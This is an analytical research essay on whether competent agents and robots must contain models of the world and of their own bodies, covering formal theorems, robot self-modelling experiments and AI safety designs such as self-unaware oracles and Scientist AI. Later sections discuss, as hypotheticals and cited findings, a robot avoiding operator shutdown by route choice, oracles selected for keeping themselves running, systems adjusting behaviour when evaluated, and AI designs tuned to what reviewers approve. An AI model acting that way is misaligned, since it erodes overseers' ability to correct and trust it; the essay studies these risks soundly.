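In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They consider agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They prove that, unless such an agent is optimal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed level below 1 on some deep enough goal. Small shortcomings multiply, so an agent whose way of opening a door works 99 per cent as often as the best way will succeed only about 37 per cent as often at a goal that requires opening the door 100 times.

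This weakens the suggestion by Richens and colleagues that even a poor agent must have a highly accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. An agent of the kind that Lu and colleagues describe could not maintain the same failure rate on all goals as the depth increased. This does not refute the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers goals up to a fixed depth and needs only a small subset of them.

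Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. The three bounds on the error for p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 are as follows.

| What the theorem assumes about the agent | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Never randomises, competent at all goals | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| May randomise, competent at all goals | 0.189 | 0.046 |
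| Never randomises, certified for this transition | 0.043 | 0.032 |

Certification gives a much tighter bound at moderate depth. But 0.031 of its error comes from the failure rate and does not shrink with depth, so the original bound is tighter for deep enough goals.

Certification also requires someone to already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it. Behaviour alone is not enough, because Lu and colleagues show that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

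Another experiment tested certification in a maze of 625 cells. A key and a door were placed at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent took near-optimal routes to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This agent also planned with a model learned from random wandering, so the experiment supports the certification method but does not show that competence produces models. The theorem suggests that an agent competent in only part of its environment needs an accurate model of only that part.

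### Whether the agent uses the model

The main objection to all these results is that a researcher may be able to recover a model from an agent's choices even if the agent never uses one. Richens and colleagues accept this, writing that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for a particular purpose such as planning. The term "world model" adds to the difficulty because its meaning is surprisingly ambiguous, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), which notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

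A robot could choose between the buttons by consulting a printed list that has "red" or "green" next to each value of k. Someone who read the whole list could find where the entries change color and work out the drawer's probability, but the robot only ever reads one line.

The proof needs few enough goals for a list of first actions to cover them. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 tries for each, the list needs only about 50,000 lines, which would fit in a small file. A list covering every goal would be impossibly long because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that handles many more goals than the proof needs probably does store a compact model, something like the probabilities, and calculate its choices from it, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

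Even the robot with the list differs from Watt's governor, because its choices change with the goal in a way that matches how the drawer behaves. The information on the list therefore affects what the robot does. It is still unclear whether the robot could also use this information in a situation the list does not cover. The same question came up with the single-rule controller for the delayed hand.

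### Body, policy and shutdown

The assumptions in these papers determine how far their results could apply to the self. The papers do not set out to prove that agents have self-models, and what the assumptions imply about body, policy and shutdown is an inference that the papers do not prove.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a model of transitions between states of the environment. Those states can include the agent's body, such as the angle of a robot's elbow or the charge in its battery. If they include the elbow's angle, a robot that is competent at deep goals involving that joint must encode how likely each motor command is to move the elbow from one angle to another. The theorem supports link 3, the step from controlling a body to modelling it, better than the older theorems do, because it requires a predictive model and not just a mapping.

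This is still a limited self-model. The theorem treats the elbow and the drawer alike, and the agent doesn't need to represent either as its own. As with the arm that held its link level, fixed features such as weight matter only through their effects. Zhu likewise assumes a fixed body for simplicity, and suggests adding a variable for agents that operate in several bodies. Such an agent would have to tell its bodies apart, at least where they called for different actions.

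The policy is not among the states. The transition probabilities describe what happens after an action, regardless of how the agent chose it. An engineer could include part of the controller in the states, such as the temperature of its processor, and a competent agent might then have to model that part too. But if the states included the whole policy, the current state would determine the next action. The transition probabilities for all the other actions, which the theorem relies on, would then have no clear meaning.

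An imperfect agent could still benefit from information about its own limits. Suppose the best possible robot would repair a machine with probability 0.8, but this robot would succeed with probability only 0.5. It could also fetch an engineer, who would succeed with probability 0.7. Relative to the best robot's 0.8, its failure rate is 0.375 if it attempts the repair and 0.125 if it fetches the engineer. To keep that rate below 0.2, it has to make the choice that suits its own skill, which is to fetch the engineer, even though the best robot would attempt the repair. However, a fixed habit of fetching the engineer would be enough, and the extraction procedure would reveal nothing about the robot's skill.

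The theorem also does not address whether an agent knows it is a trained system. The proof holds the policy fixed, so it does not cover events that retrain the agent.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues excludes permanent shutdown and destruction because it assumes the agent can get from every state to every other, and a scrapped robot cannot return to work. Nayebi makes a similar assumption and notes that it rules out environments with permanently isolated regions. The assumption matters because the researcher's goals require the agent to repeat each transition many times, which is impossible if the transition destroys the agent. Richens and colleagues mention the risk of death as a reason an agent might have to succeed without repeated attempts, but their theorem does not cover environments where death is irreversible.

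A temporary shutdown can be part of the environment. Suppose a switch in a corridor stops the robot until someone restarts it in the morning. "Stopped" is then a state like any other, and a robot that has to plan routes through the corridor may need to model the switch. But if the switch stops the robot only once in a thousand passes, the bound may be too loose to require even a model of the switch.

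The exclusion of permanent shutdown may be specific to this proof and not apply to competent agents in general. A researcher could ask the robot to choose between crossing a weak bridge intact and having the drawer open more than k times in ten pushes. The robot would need to cross only once, because the drawer gives a scale for the risk. If it chose well for every k, its policy would have to encode roughly how likely the bridge was to collapse under it. Competence at such goals would therefore require the robot to predict its own destruction, at least as an event in its environment, but a robot whose goals never involved that kind of risk would not need to.

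## What robots and trained agents learn about their own bodies

The theorems about general agents don't establish how a robot would come to encode the way its elbow moves, or whether it would use that information. Some roboticists explicitly train a robot to model its body, then test what it can do with the model. Others train a controller by reward, for example to walk, then check whether it has encoded information about the body that the task didn't explicitly require. Only this second kind of experiment can test the claim in link 4 that a self-model will appear even if nobody builds one in. The first kind is still relevant because it shows how much a body model helps, and so how strongly training might favour one.

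### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motors and two tilt sensors, and gave it no description of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models, each with limbs arranged in a way that might explain the readings. It then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, made that movement, and used the result to improve the models. After 16 movements, it searched in simulation for a gait that would move the best model forwards, and tried that gait in reality.

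When the robot chose its movements in this way, it found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 when it moved at random. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, and the robot adjusted the limb lengths in its best earlier model. Its estimate of the damaged leg's length, actually 9.7 centimetres, was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 or 5.6 after random movements. With the new model, it found a different gait and moved forwards again.

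But the robots in this comparison all learned a body model and differed only in how they collected the data. The only comparison without a model was with random gaits, which didn't take the robot in any particular direction. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) lists earlier methods that adjust a legged robot's control parameters directly, two of which took 80 minutes and three hours on four-legged robots. The self-modelling robot needed only 16 movements to build its model, but it also evaluated about 250,000 candidate models in simulation, so it reduced physical trials by doing more computation.

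Kwiatkowski and Lipson later used a neural network as the model. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), an article from Columbia University, reports that their four-jointed arm made about a thousand random movements. After less than 35 hours of training, the model matched the arm to within about four centimetres. The arm then picked up objects and dropped them into a container with 100 per cent success when it could correct its position between steps, and 44 per cent when it relied on the model alone. A rough body model was therefore enough when feedback could correct its errors.

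### Models of the whole body

A robot that can predict only where its hand will be may hit something with its elbow. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a network to predict the distance from any point in space to the robot's surface, given the robot's joint angles. Five depth cameras scanned a real arm in 7,888 random poses, taking about eight seconds for each. The model was accurate to about one per cent of the space the arm works in.

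To find a pose that touches a ball, the planner starts with thousands of sets of joint angles and adjusts them until the model places the arm's surface on the ball. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle in the way, the planner proposed 95 paths it predicted would be collision-free, and 92 were. The robot certainly uses its body model, because the planner computes its plans from that model.

The researchers also trained two networks to predict the hand's position. One reused part of the body model and was off by about 0.5 centimetres, while the other was trained from scratch and was off by 1.3 centimetres. This suggests learning the shape of the whole arm helped with a narrower task, although the first network had also learned from scans the second never received.

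The robot could also use the model to diagnose damage. When the researchers unplugged a motor, its joint stayed at 90 degrees. The robot searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images, and it always found about 90 degrees for that joint, whatever the command. About 50 new scans were enough to update the model.

Later work needed less equipment. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023; journal version 2025) used a single ordinary camera, and retrained the model after replacing one link of the arm with a bent one. In *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to soft robots, which are hard to describe with equations. Their network learned from two to three hours of video how each point on a robot moves in response to each command. When they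 attached 350 grams of weights to a soft platform, it tilted visibly at rest, but the controller still brought it to within about 7 millimetres of the target. The controller could cope with this load, which was absent in training, without retraining because the camera kept supplying feedback.

These results show that body models work, but comparisons with good controllers that lack one are rarer. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) made such a comparison in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, using a legged robot with 12 motors and a forward-facing camera. A gait generator proposes 100 sets of commands, the body model predicts how each would move the robot, and the robot carries out the best one. The robot did better with the model than with the gait generator alone, but each method had only three real-world trials. *Shape-Interpretable Visual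 Self-Modeling Enables Geometry-Aware Continuum Robot Control* (2026) reported clear advantages over a controller that turns images directly into commands. That comparison used one representative controller and a robot that bends along its whole length like a tentacle, so the advantages may not hold for simpler bodies.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model can reproduce images of a robot well and still be wrong about the robot's joints. Their model represents the axis of each joint explicitly. On a real six-jointed arm, its median error in predicting the hand's position was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. *BendGS* (2026) predicts the next shape of a bending robot more accurately than earlier models, but leaves the use of these predictions in closed-loop control to future work.

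A body model can also help a general-purpose AI system control a robot. In *Know Your Body* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, chooses the robot's commands without further training. It consults a separate, partial body model before acting. This body model keeps lasting facts, such as the shape of a finger, apart from temporary ones, such as how the hand is holding a tool. When the robot changes its grip, the system discards only the temporary facts.

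### Which body is mine?

A robot that learns about its body from a camera is usually the only body in view. If a person or another robot is also visible, it must first work out which body is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a humanoid with 29 joints, using only its joint readings and images from a fixed camera.

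The method trains a network to score joint readings and images from the same moment higher than mismatched pairs. The robot's joint readings should match one of the bodies in an image taken at the same moment, but probably none of the bodies in an image from another moment, when the robot was in a different pose. To score the pairs correctly, the network has to find the body that moves with the readings, and it learns to do this without anyone labeling the robot in the images.

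The network picked the right body 99.7 per cent of the time when the other body was a person's, and 99.5 per cent when it was an identical robot's in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 43 per cent on the first test and 62 per cent on the second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 63 and 59 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. These two systems received the joint angles and the image but had no training on this robot, so their general ability had not given them a usable model of its body.

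The humanoid then learned a three-dimensional model of its body from images of the body it had identified as its own. Using this model, it reached a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to pass its arm through a hole in a board to reach the lamp, it succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in some of the training images, parts of the other body appeared in the model.

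### Recovering from damage without a new body model

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, notes that a controller's body model can stop describing the robot accurately. A damaged robot does not necessarily have to update the model, however. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) identifies two broad approaches, self-modelling and control adaptation. In control adaptation, the robot looks for an effective policy without first modelling its own body. Self-modelling needs a lot of data but can handle very large changes, while control adaptation often depends on the damaged robot behaving much like the intact one in simulation.

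The T-Resilience algorithm of 2013 is an early example of a way to recover from damage without building a new model. It searches for behaviours on a model of the undamaged robot and does not keep correcting that model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019). In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) use a simulator of the intact body to generate hundreds of behaviours in advance. The damaged robot then learns by trial and error which are still useful. A six-legged robot with damage such as a missing or shortened leg recovered most of its ability to walk to a series of targets.

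A robot can therefore recover without working out which leg is missing. However, the simulator that produced its behaviours contains a detailed model of the intact body, so the experiment does not show that body models are unnecessary. As with the thermostat, the designer used a model that the finished controller may not contain.

### Policies that infer the body from recent movement

Many walking robots now learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. A policy trained on a single simulated body may fail on a real robot that weighs more or has weaker motors, so engineers vary these properties during training. The policy then benefits from memory, because past movements help to identify how an unfamiliar body responds. Zhu makes the same point about unfamiliar environments, where even an agent that can see the full physical state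 may need its history.

Kumar and colleagues built on this in 2021 with a method called rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, an encoder network condenses the true values of properties such as load, motor strength and ground friction into a short list of numbers for the policy. The encoder and the policy are trained together using reward. The true values aren't available on a real robot, so another network learns to estimate the list from the robot's recent states and commands. *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar procedure with only the last 15 observations, few enough that the estimate can be updated as often as the policy acts.

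The list holds information about the body, but it may not record the load separately. If a heavy load and weak motors require the same stronger commands, the encoder can give both the same code, and nobody could then recover the weight from it. The list may also mix facts about the body with facts about the ground. The engineers did not specify what the encoder should put in the list, but they did supply the true values and a place to put them. The method therefore shows that information about the body is useful to a walking robot, but it is weak evidence that such information arises when engineers don't provide for it.

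A policy that controls many different robots needs this information even more. Designers can give the policy a description of each body, as Bohlinger and colleagues did in 2024 for a range of legged robots, or have the robot gather the information by moving. In *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026), a policy is rewarded for movements that help a second network estimate the body's properties. The second network's estimates of total mass were off by only about 0.25 kilograms for robots weighing up to 100 kilograms.

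The motors' maximum force and speed were much harder to estimate, because the policy had learned to stand still and make small and medium movements. These kept the robot from falling but never pushed a motor to its limit. Even a robot explicitly rewarded for learning about its body learns only what its behaviour reveals. A robot trained just to walk slowly would have even less need to store the top speed of its knees.

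### How variation and delay favour a body model

A small calculation shows how much varied bodies matter. Suppose a hand is x centimetres from a target, and a command u moves it b·u centimetres closer, where b depends on the body. If b is always 1, the rule u = x reaches the target in one step. The rule suits this body, but the controller does not need to remember anything about the body.

Suppose that b is 1 in some robots and 2 in others, and the controller isn't given the value. For a controller without a memory, the best compromise is u = ⅔x, which leaves the hand short of the target or beyond it by a third of the previous distance after each step. Starting 10 centimetres away, the hand needs three steps to come within a centimetre. A controller with a memory can divide the hand's first movement by the first command to get b, and then reach the target exactly on the second step.

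The difference is small here, but it grows with the range of possible bodies. If b can be anything from 1 to 10, the best fixed rule leaves up to nine elevenths of the remaining distance after each step and may need twelve steps, while the controller with a memory still needs two. The stored value of b is a very small model of the body, since the controller can use it to predict the next position for any command.

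Damage during training has the same effect as variation between robots, because it changes b within a robot's lifetime. A policy trained only on intact bodies has never been rewarded for detecting a broken motor. Delay increases the need for b, because a controller like the one for the delayed hand also needs it to work out what its recent commands have done, and a fixed rule can supply b only if the body never changes.

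### A predictive model that nobody trained to predict

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) tested whether withholding information from an agent produces a model. The agent, a neural network, had to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it. At each step, it received a real observation with probability p. Otherwise, it received the output of a second network, whose inputs were the previous observation and the agent's last action. They trained both networks to maximize reward on the task and did not reward the second one for accurate predictions.

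The agent still succeeded when p was 10 per cent, so it saw a real observation once every ten steps on average. At 5 per cent, it succeeded about half the time. To find out whether the second network had become a model of the cart and pole, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely on that network's output and then tried them on the real task. This worked best with networks from agents that had seen only about 3 to 5 per cent of real observations. Some of the new policies could swing up the real pole, although they usually balanced it only briefly. When real observations were plentiful, the agent did not need the second network, and the network did not learn the dynamics.

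A predictive model can therefore arise from reward alone, as link 4 requires, but only when the task gives the agent a use for it. The model contained no more than the agent needed. In one model the pole balanced at a slight tilt, which did little harm because balancing is easy and the agent could correct the error by occasionally looking at the real pole. Freeman and colleagues point out that a controller designed for a badly wrong model, with the wrong pole length and cart weight, can often keep an upright pole balanced.

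The experiment made it easy for a model to appear, because the researchers provided a separate network whose output had the same form as an observation. They also usually kept the policy small, so that it could not use an output that looked nothing like an observation. In an ordinary network, the same information might be spread over many neurons and be much harder to recognise.

### Telling presence from use

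Researchers often look for such information by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts a quantity from the main network's activity. In 2018, a group at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block with a robot hand, varying properties such as the block's size during training. After the policy had handled a block for five simulated seconds, a probe could predict from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average, with about 80 per cent accuracy. The policy had stored this information without being trained to do so, but the information was about the block rather than the hand.

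A probe can test whether a policy encodes a property of the robot's body only if that property varies. If the robot always weighs 12 kilograms, a probe can be right every time by outputting 12, whatever the policy encodes.

Even when a probe finds information in a policy, the policy may not use it. A heavily loaded robot accelerates more slowly, so any record of its recent speeds carries information about the load. A probe could read the load from that record even if the policy responds only to speed. To show that the policy uses the information, researchers have to alter it and see whether behaviour changes to match. Suppose the controller in the earlier calculation has stored a value of 1 for b, the hand is 10 centimetres from the target, and researchers overwrite the stored value with 2. The next command will change from 10 to 5 if the controller uses the value, and stay at 10 if it doesn't.

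OpenAI's later work on a Rubik's cube came closer to such a test. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a run, the hand slowed down, then recovered as it kept handling the cube. This showed that the policy was using its memory, but not which part of the memory mattered or whether that part concerned the hand or the cube. Rapid motor adaptation allows a more precise test because the list of numbers is a separate input. Researchers could give the policy the list for a heavy load while the robot carries a light one, and check whether the robot pushes too hard.

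### A stable group of neurons

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, claim to have found a self in policies not designed to contain one. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, and repeated the cycle many times with the same network. They reasoned that the body is what the three tasks have in common, so whatever stays the same in the network across tasks should encode the body.

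They grouped neurons that were active together and measured how much each group changed from one behaviour to the next. The largest group, which they call the "self", was on average 16.9 percentage points more stable than the rest. In the quadruped, it had about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. The separation was much weaker in policies trained for just as long on a single behaviour. A six-legged robot and a robot arm showed the same pattern.

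Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also froze or scrambled some of the neurons when a robot started on a new behaviour. Freezing part of the stable group did less harm than freezing the same number of other neurons, and scrambling part of it did more harm than scrambling the others. The differences were small. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their paired runs, about 92 per cent of the resamples supported the stable group's importance, and more than 99 per cent did when they ranked the results within each type of transition.

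So the stable group matters for the robot's behavior, but the experiment does not show that it encodes the body. Walking, turning and hopping shared the same floor, friction and gravity as well as the same body, so a group of neurons that tracks contact with the ground would be just as stable. Freezing neurons that hardly change should do little harm, whatever they encode.

Because the body never varied, no probe could have read a leg length or a motor's strength from the network. One could repeat the experiment with robots whose legs differ in length, test whether the stable group encodes the length, and then change that signal to see whether the robot steps as if its legs were longer. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues mention changes to the body as a possible next step. For now, their result supports only the more limited conclusion that training on several behaviours produces a reusable core.

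### What the robots model

In these experiments, the self that is modelled is almost always the body. Lipson told Columbia Engineering that self-modelling is "a primitive form of self-awareness", though trivial compared with that of humans. The humanoid that finds itself in a crowd comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "self", because it distinguishes its own body from others. But it identifies its body only as the one that matches its joint readings. If another robot copied its pose exactly, it could not tell the two apart from those readings alone.

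A few of these systems also have some information about their own processing. The four-legged robot of 2006 chose its movements based on how much its candidate models disagreed. Across 30 runs, greater disagreement tended to go with larger errors, so it gave the robot a rough indication of how reliable the models were. The legged robot with the forward-facing camera may have learned the delay in its sensing as part of its body model. In both cases, the information is about as limited as the uncertainty that a Kalman filter calculates.

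Freeman and colleagues' agent swung up the pole without even a signal to indicate whether an observation was real or came from its own second network. Evarts wrote that Kwiatkowski and Lipson were exploring in 2019 whether robots could model their own minds as well as their bodies. That would be a different project from the body models of 2026, which describe shapes, joints and the effects of commands.

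None of these experiments involves information about being a trained system. When the arm with the unplugged motor retrained its body model, the updated model included a joint stuck at 90 degrees, but nothing about the retraining or the people who had unplugged the motor.

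## Whether a domain-restricted system can lack a self-model

None of the tasks in these experiments required information about being a trained system. Several AI safety researchers would like to keep such information, or information about people, out of much more capable systems. According to link 4 of the argument for a self-model, such a system will either be incompetent or acquire the information its designers left out.

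### What the designers leave out

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". It would learn by predicting hidden parts of a large dataset. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project uses that computer, but it would treat the project like any other news item. To cure cancer, people would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody finds a cure, then try the method it describes. Byrnes argued that a system without the information that it exists could not plan to preserve itself or manipulate anyone.

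Byrnes's proposal has drawbacks. It rules out reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns from the results of its actions has to represent which actions are its own. It also needs a person to carry out whatever the oracle suggests. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build such a system, and that a predictor often benefits from the information that it affects the world. Byrnes withdrew two of his examples. Later that year, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He also suspected that self-unawareness would make the system worse at modelling the world, since it seems useful to know how one came to believe something.

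Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, wanted to leave models of people out of AI systems instead, mainly because human review is less reliable when a system has learned what reviewers like. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and people review each design. If one design in ten is good, and the reviewers approve 90 per cent of good designs and 20 per cent of bad ones, an approved design is good one time in three. If the system has learned the reviewers' tastes and 80 per cent of its bad designs pass, an approved design is good only one time in nine. Kumar and Garrabrant also fear that a faulty system with an accurate model of people could easily end up manipulating them. They admit that human models are hard to avoid, because even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote it.

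STEM AI, which Evan Hubinger described in 2020, applies this idea to technical work. Engineers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the network to check that it models nothing else. The system might design new materials but be poorly equipped to deceive people. Hubinger pointed out that it could still build another AI system that does model the outside world. It also couldn't help researchers make later AI systems do what people want, because that work requires modeling people.

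In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system without agency that estimates the probability of an answer to a question. It would have no lasting goals and no built-in awareness of its situation. To keep a hidden agent from working out its situation, the system would keep no memory between questions, and the questions would avoid mentioning it where possible. They also discuss narrow agents, such as a system that operates a drug-discovery robot, and suggest choosing domains that do not teach an agent persuasion or hacking.

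The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), relies less on keeping the system uninformed. It lets the predictor forecast what will happen if its own answers are released, but removes any incentive to influence the result, because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Any agency users need goes into separate code that people can inspect. A system that recognised itself in its model of the world would therefore defeat Byrnes's original design, but not necessarily this one.

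### When a predictor becomes a controller

The best argument against these designs is that success can make a system part of the world it models. Suppose Byrnes's oracle finds a cure for cancer, newspapers report it, and the oracle goes on learning from the newspapers. Byrnes accepts that it would then model AI oracles, including the one in Mexico, because they affect the events it predicts. The theorems about general agents support this, since they link wide competence to a model of whatever affects success. Freeman and colleagues' cart-and-pole agent shows that such a model can arise even when nobody rewards prediction. A plausible inference is that if the oracle also had a record of its own computations, it might match them to the news reports and so identify itself.

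A pure predictor, such as a weather forecaster, regulates nothing, so the control theorems do not apply to it. Conant and Ashby's proof compares actions by their outcomes. If tomorrow's weather is the same whatever the forecast, the proof gives no reason to prefer one forecast to another. The internal model principle requires a feedback loop, which a weather forecaster does not have. A good forecaster does contain a model of the weather, because its designers trained it to predict the weather, but that model need not include the forecaster.

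This reply fails if a forecast changes what it forecasts. Suppose a weak bank has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing this month. If a trusted system publishes a high forecast, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 99 per cent would then both be correct once published. A common scoring rule penalises a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For a correct forecast, the average penalty equals the entropy of the outcome, which is 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 99. A training process that published forecasts before scoring them would therefore favour the 99 per cent forecast. The predictor would then be a regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense, with the forecast as its action and low entropy as its measure of success.

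Even this predictor would need information only about how depositors react to forecasts. It wouldn't need to represent that the forecasts are its own, let alone that somebody trained it.

The designers try to break the loop during training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of a prediction when choosing it, which leaves only one correct answer. Byrnes would fix the training data and their order in advance. Users of Scientist AI could ask how likely a collapse is if nobody ever sees the answer. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, adds a check before release. The system estimates the chance of harm with and without releasing the answer, and withholds it if the difference is too large.

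Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite this check. Such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training does not directly reward this. The design depends on a method for separating facts from people's claims in the training data. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this method but no finished algorithm. Their proof concerns danger, so it does not settle whether the predictor has a self-model.

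A system that never acts may be less competent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that such a system cannot work out what causes what unless somebody supplies causal assumptions. Records of other people's experiments partly address this objection, and in the 2025 design people can carry out experiments that Scientist AI suggests. This is probably slower than letting the system explore, and it means the system's suggestions affect its own data.

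Customers also want agents. Robert Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports Bengio's view that the same honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as reliable in practice. Such an agent acts on the world, so the control arguments apply to the combined system even if they don't apply to the predictor inside it.

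Another commenter on Byrnes's post raised a problem that does not depend on self-models. Suppose many groups run oracles, and some oracles happen to give answers that encourage their owners to keep them running. After a few years, most of the surviving oracles may do this, even if none contains any information about itself. Leaving out a self-model can prevent an oracle from planning its own survival, but it does not prevent this selection.

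### Four systems and three kinds of self-model

The table lists the minimum that each of four systems would have to represent to do its job well. The entries are inferences from the theorems and experiments described so far, not measurements.

| System | Its body | Its own processing | Being a trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Nothing | At most, the time and memory left | Nothing |
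| Controller of a fixed industrial process | Very little about its valves | Whether its commands take effect | Nothing |
| Laboratory arm with wear and delay | Effects of commands, current wear | Its delay, if that varies | Nothing |
| Long-running maintenance robot | Movement, battery, faults | Its skill at different jobs, if that varies | Nothing that a theorem requires |

A theorem prover searches for a proof of a mathematical statement, and a separate program checks the result. The prover controls the state of its search, so link 1 applies in a weak sense. But engineers supply the rules of inference, so it can compute the effect of every step without learning anything. Links 2 and 3 do not apply, because it has no body. If it has ten minutes for each problem, it might benefit from a clock that signals when to switch to a quicker method, though a fixed timetable could do the same job.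 The situation changes if engineers let the prover run arbitrary programs or request more computers, because it can then act on the machines that run it.

For a fixed industrial process, such as keeping the water level in a boiler drum, link 1 holds in the internal model principle's sense, so the controller needs a copy of the dynamics of any lasting disturbance it must cancel completely. It needs little information about its valves, which one could call its body. If a worn valve passes 10 per cent less water, an integral term opens the valve further until the level is right. One cannot tell from the value of that term whether the valve has worn or the boiler is using more water.

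Even these simple controllers often contain one fact about their own situation. When an operator runs the valve by hand, an integral term can keep summing an error that the controller cannot correct. If the level stays 2 centimetres low for an hour, the sum grows by 120 centimetre-minutes, and the controller opens the valve much too far when it takes over again. Engineers therefore add a signal that indicates whether the controller's commands reach the valve. This signal in effect records that somebody has taken the controller out of the loop, but not who did so or why, and the controller cannot prevent it.

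Links 2 and 3 apply to a laboratory arm whose motors wear and whose camera images arrive late. Like the delayed hand, it has to use its recent commands to work out where it is. If those commands add up to 2 centimetres but the worn motors deliver only 90 per cent of the movement, the estimate is off by 2 millimetres, which is enough to miss a narrow tube. The controller therefore needs to estimate the wear as well as record its commands. If image processing time varies, it also benefits from measuring its own delay. It still has no use for the information that somebody trained it. It has to avoid people's hands, but it can treat them as moving obstacles.

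The maintenance robot is the hardest case for the designers. It pursues many different goals, each with many steps, so link 1 applies in the sense of a predictive model, and links 2 and 3 extend that model to its body. It also has to choose jobs that suit its skill. For example, an unskilled robot does better to fetch an engineer. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not require the robot to represent its training or permanent shutdown, but representing either could become useful if it works for years.

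### From battery level to shutdown

Suppose the robot has a 500 watt-hour battery. A five-hour job at 80 watts uses 400 watt-hours, and the trip to the charger uses 60. A new battery is enough, but one that has lost 15 per cent of its capacity holds only 425 watt-hours and leaves the robot stranded. To accept the right jobs, the robot has to track the age of its battery as well as its charge.

Faults and resets matter in the same way. A robot with a slipping wheel should allow more time for a journey. If a nightly reset erases its working memory, it should finish a delicate repair before the reset or leave itself a note. Once it can ask people for repairs, its model includes them too, because they change what its body can do. The robot then has information about itself as something people maintain, although nobody set out to give it a self-model.

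A robot's model can include the effects of shutdown without any concept of being switched off. Suppose the robot has to restart a pump before evening. The short route passes a control room where operators shut the robot down on three trips in ten. When they don't, it restarts the pump in time on 95 per cent of trips, so its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67 per cent. A longer route gives it an 80 per cent chance. A competent robot takes the longer route and so avoids shutdown, even if it has learned only that trips past the control room often end early. Domain restriction is meant to prevent this behaviour, but a modest model of the building can produce it.

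For the robot to know that it is a trained system would be a further step in the same direction. If engineers retrain it every month and each update improves its welding, it could do better by postponing difficult welds until after the next update. To work this out in general, it would need to represent that people change its policy, but in this one case a habit of doing difficult welds at the start of the month would be enough.

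Each step in this route is inferred from how a variable becomes useful to a planner, but the experiments with learned body models do not test whether training takes a robot from one step to the next.

A robot built on a language model may develop a self-model much more directly. Text written by people contains many descriptions of how engineers train AI systems, test them and switch them off, so the robot would only have to connect these descriptions with its own situation. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing systems can detect when somebody is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Whether such systems develop a self-model probably depends more on the training data than on the demands of control. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly consider models of people much less likely to develop in a system trained in a virtual world than in one trained on human text and video. However,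 a robot trained in a virtual world would not understand ordinary instructions, and engineers would have to specify each job in some other way.

### Design choices and their costs

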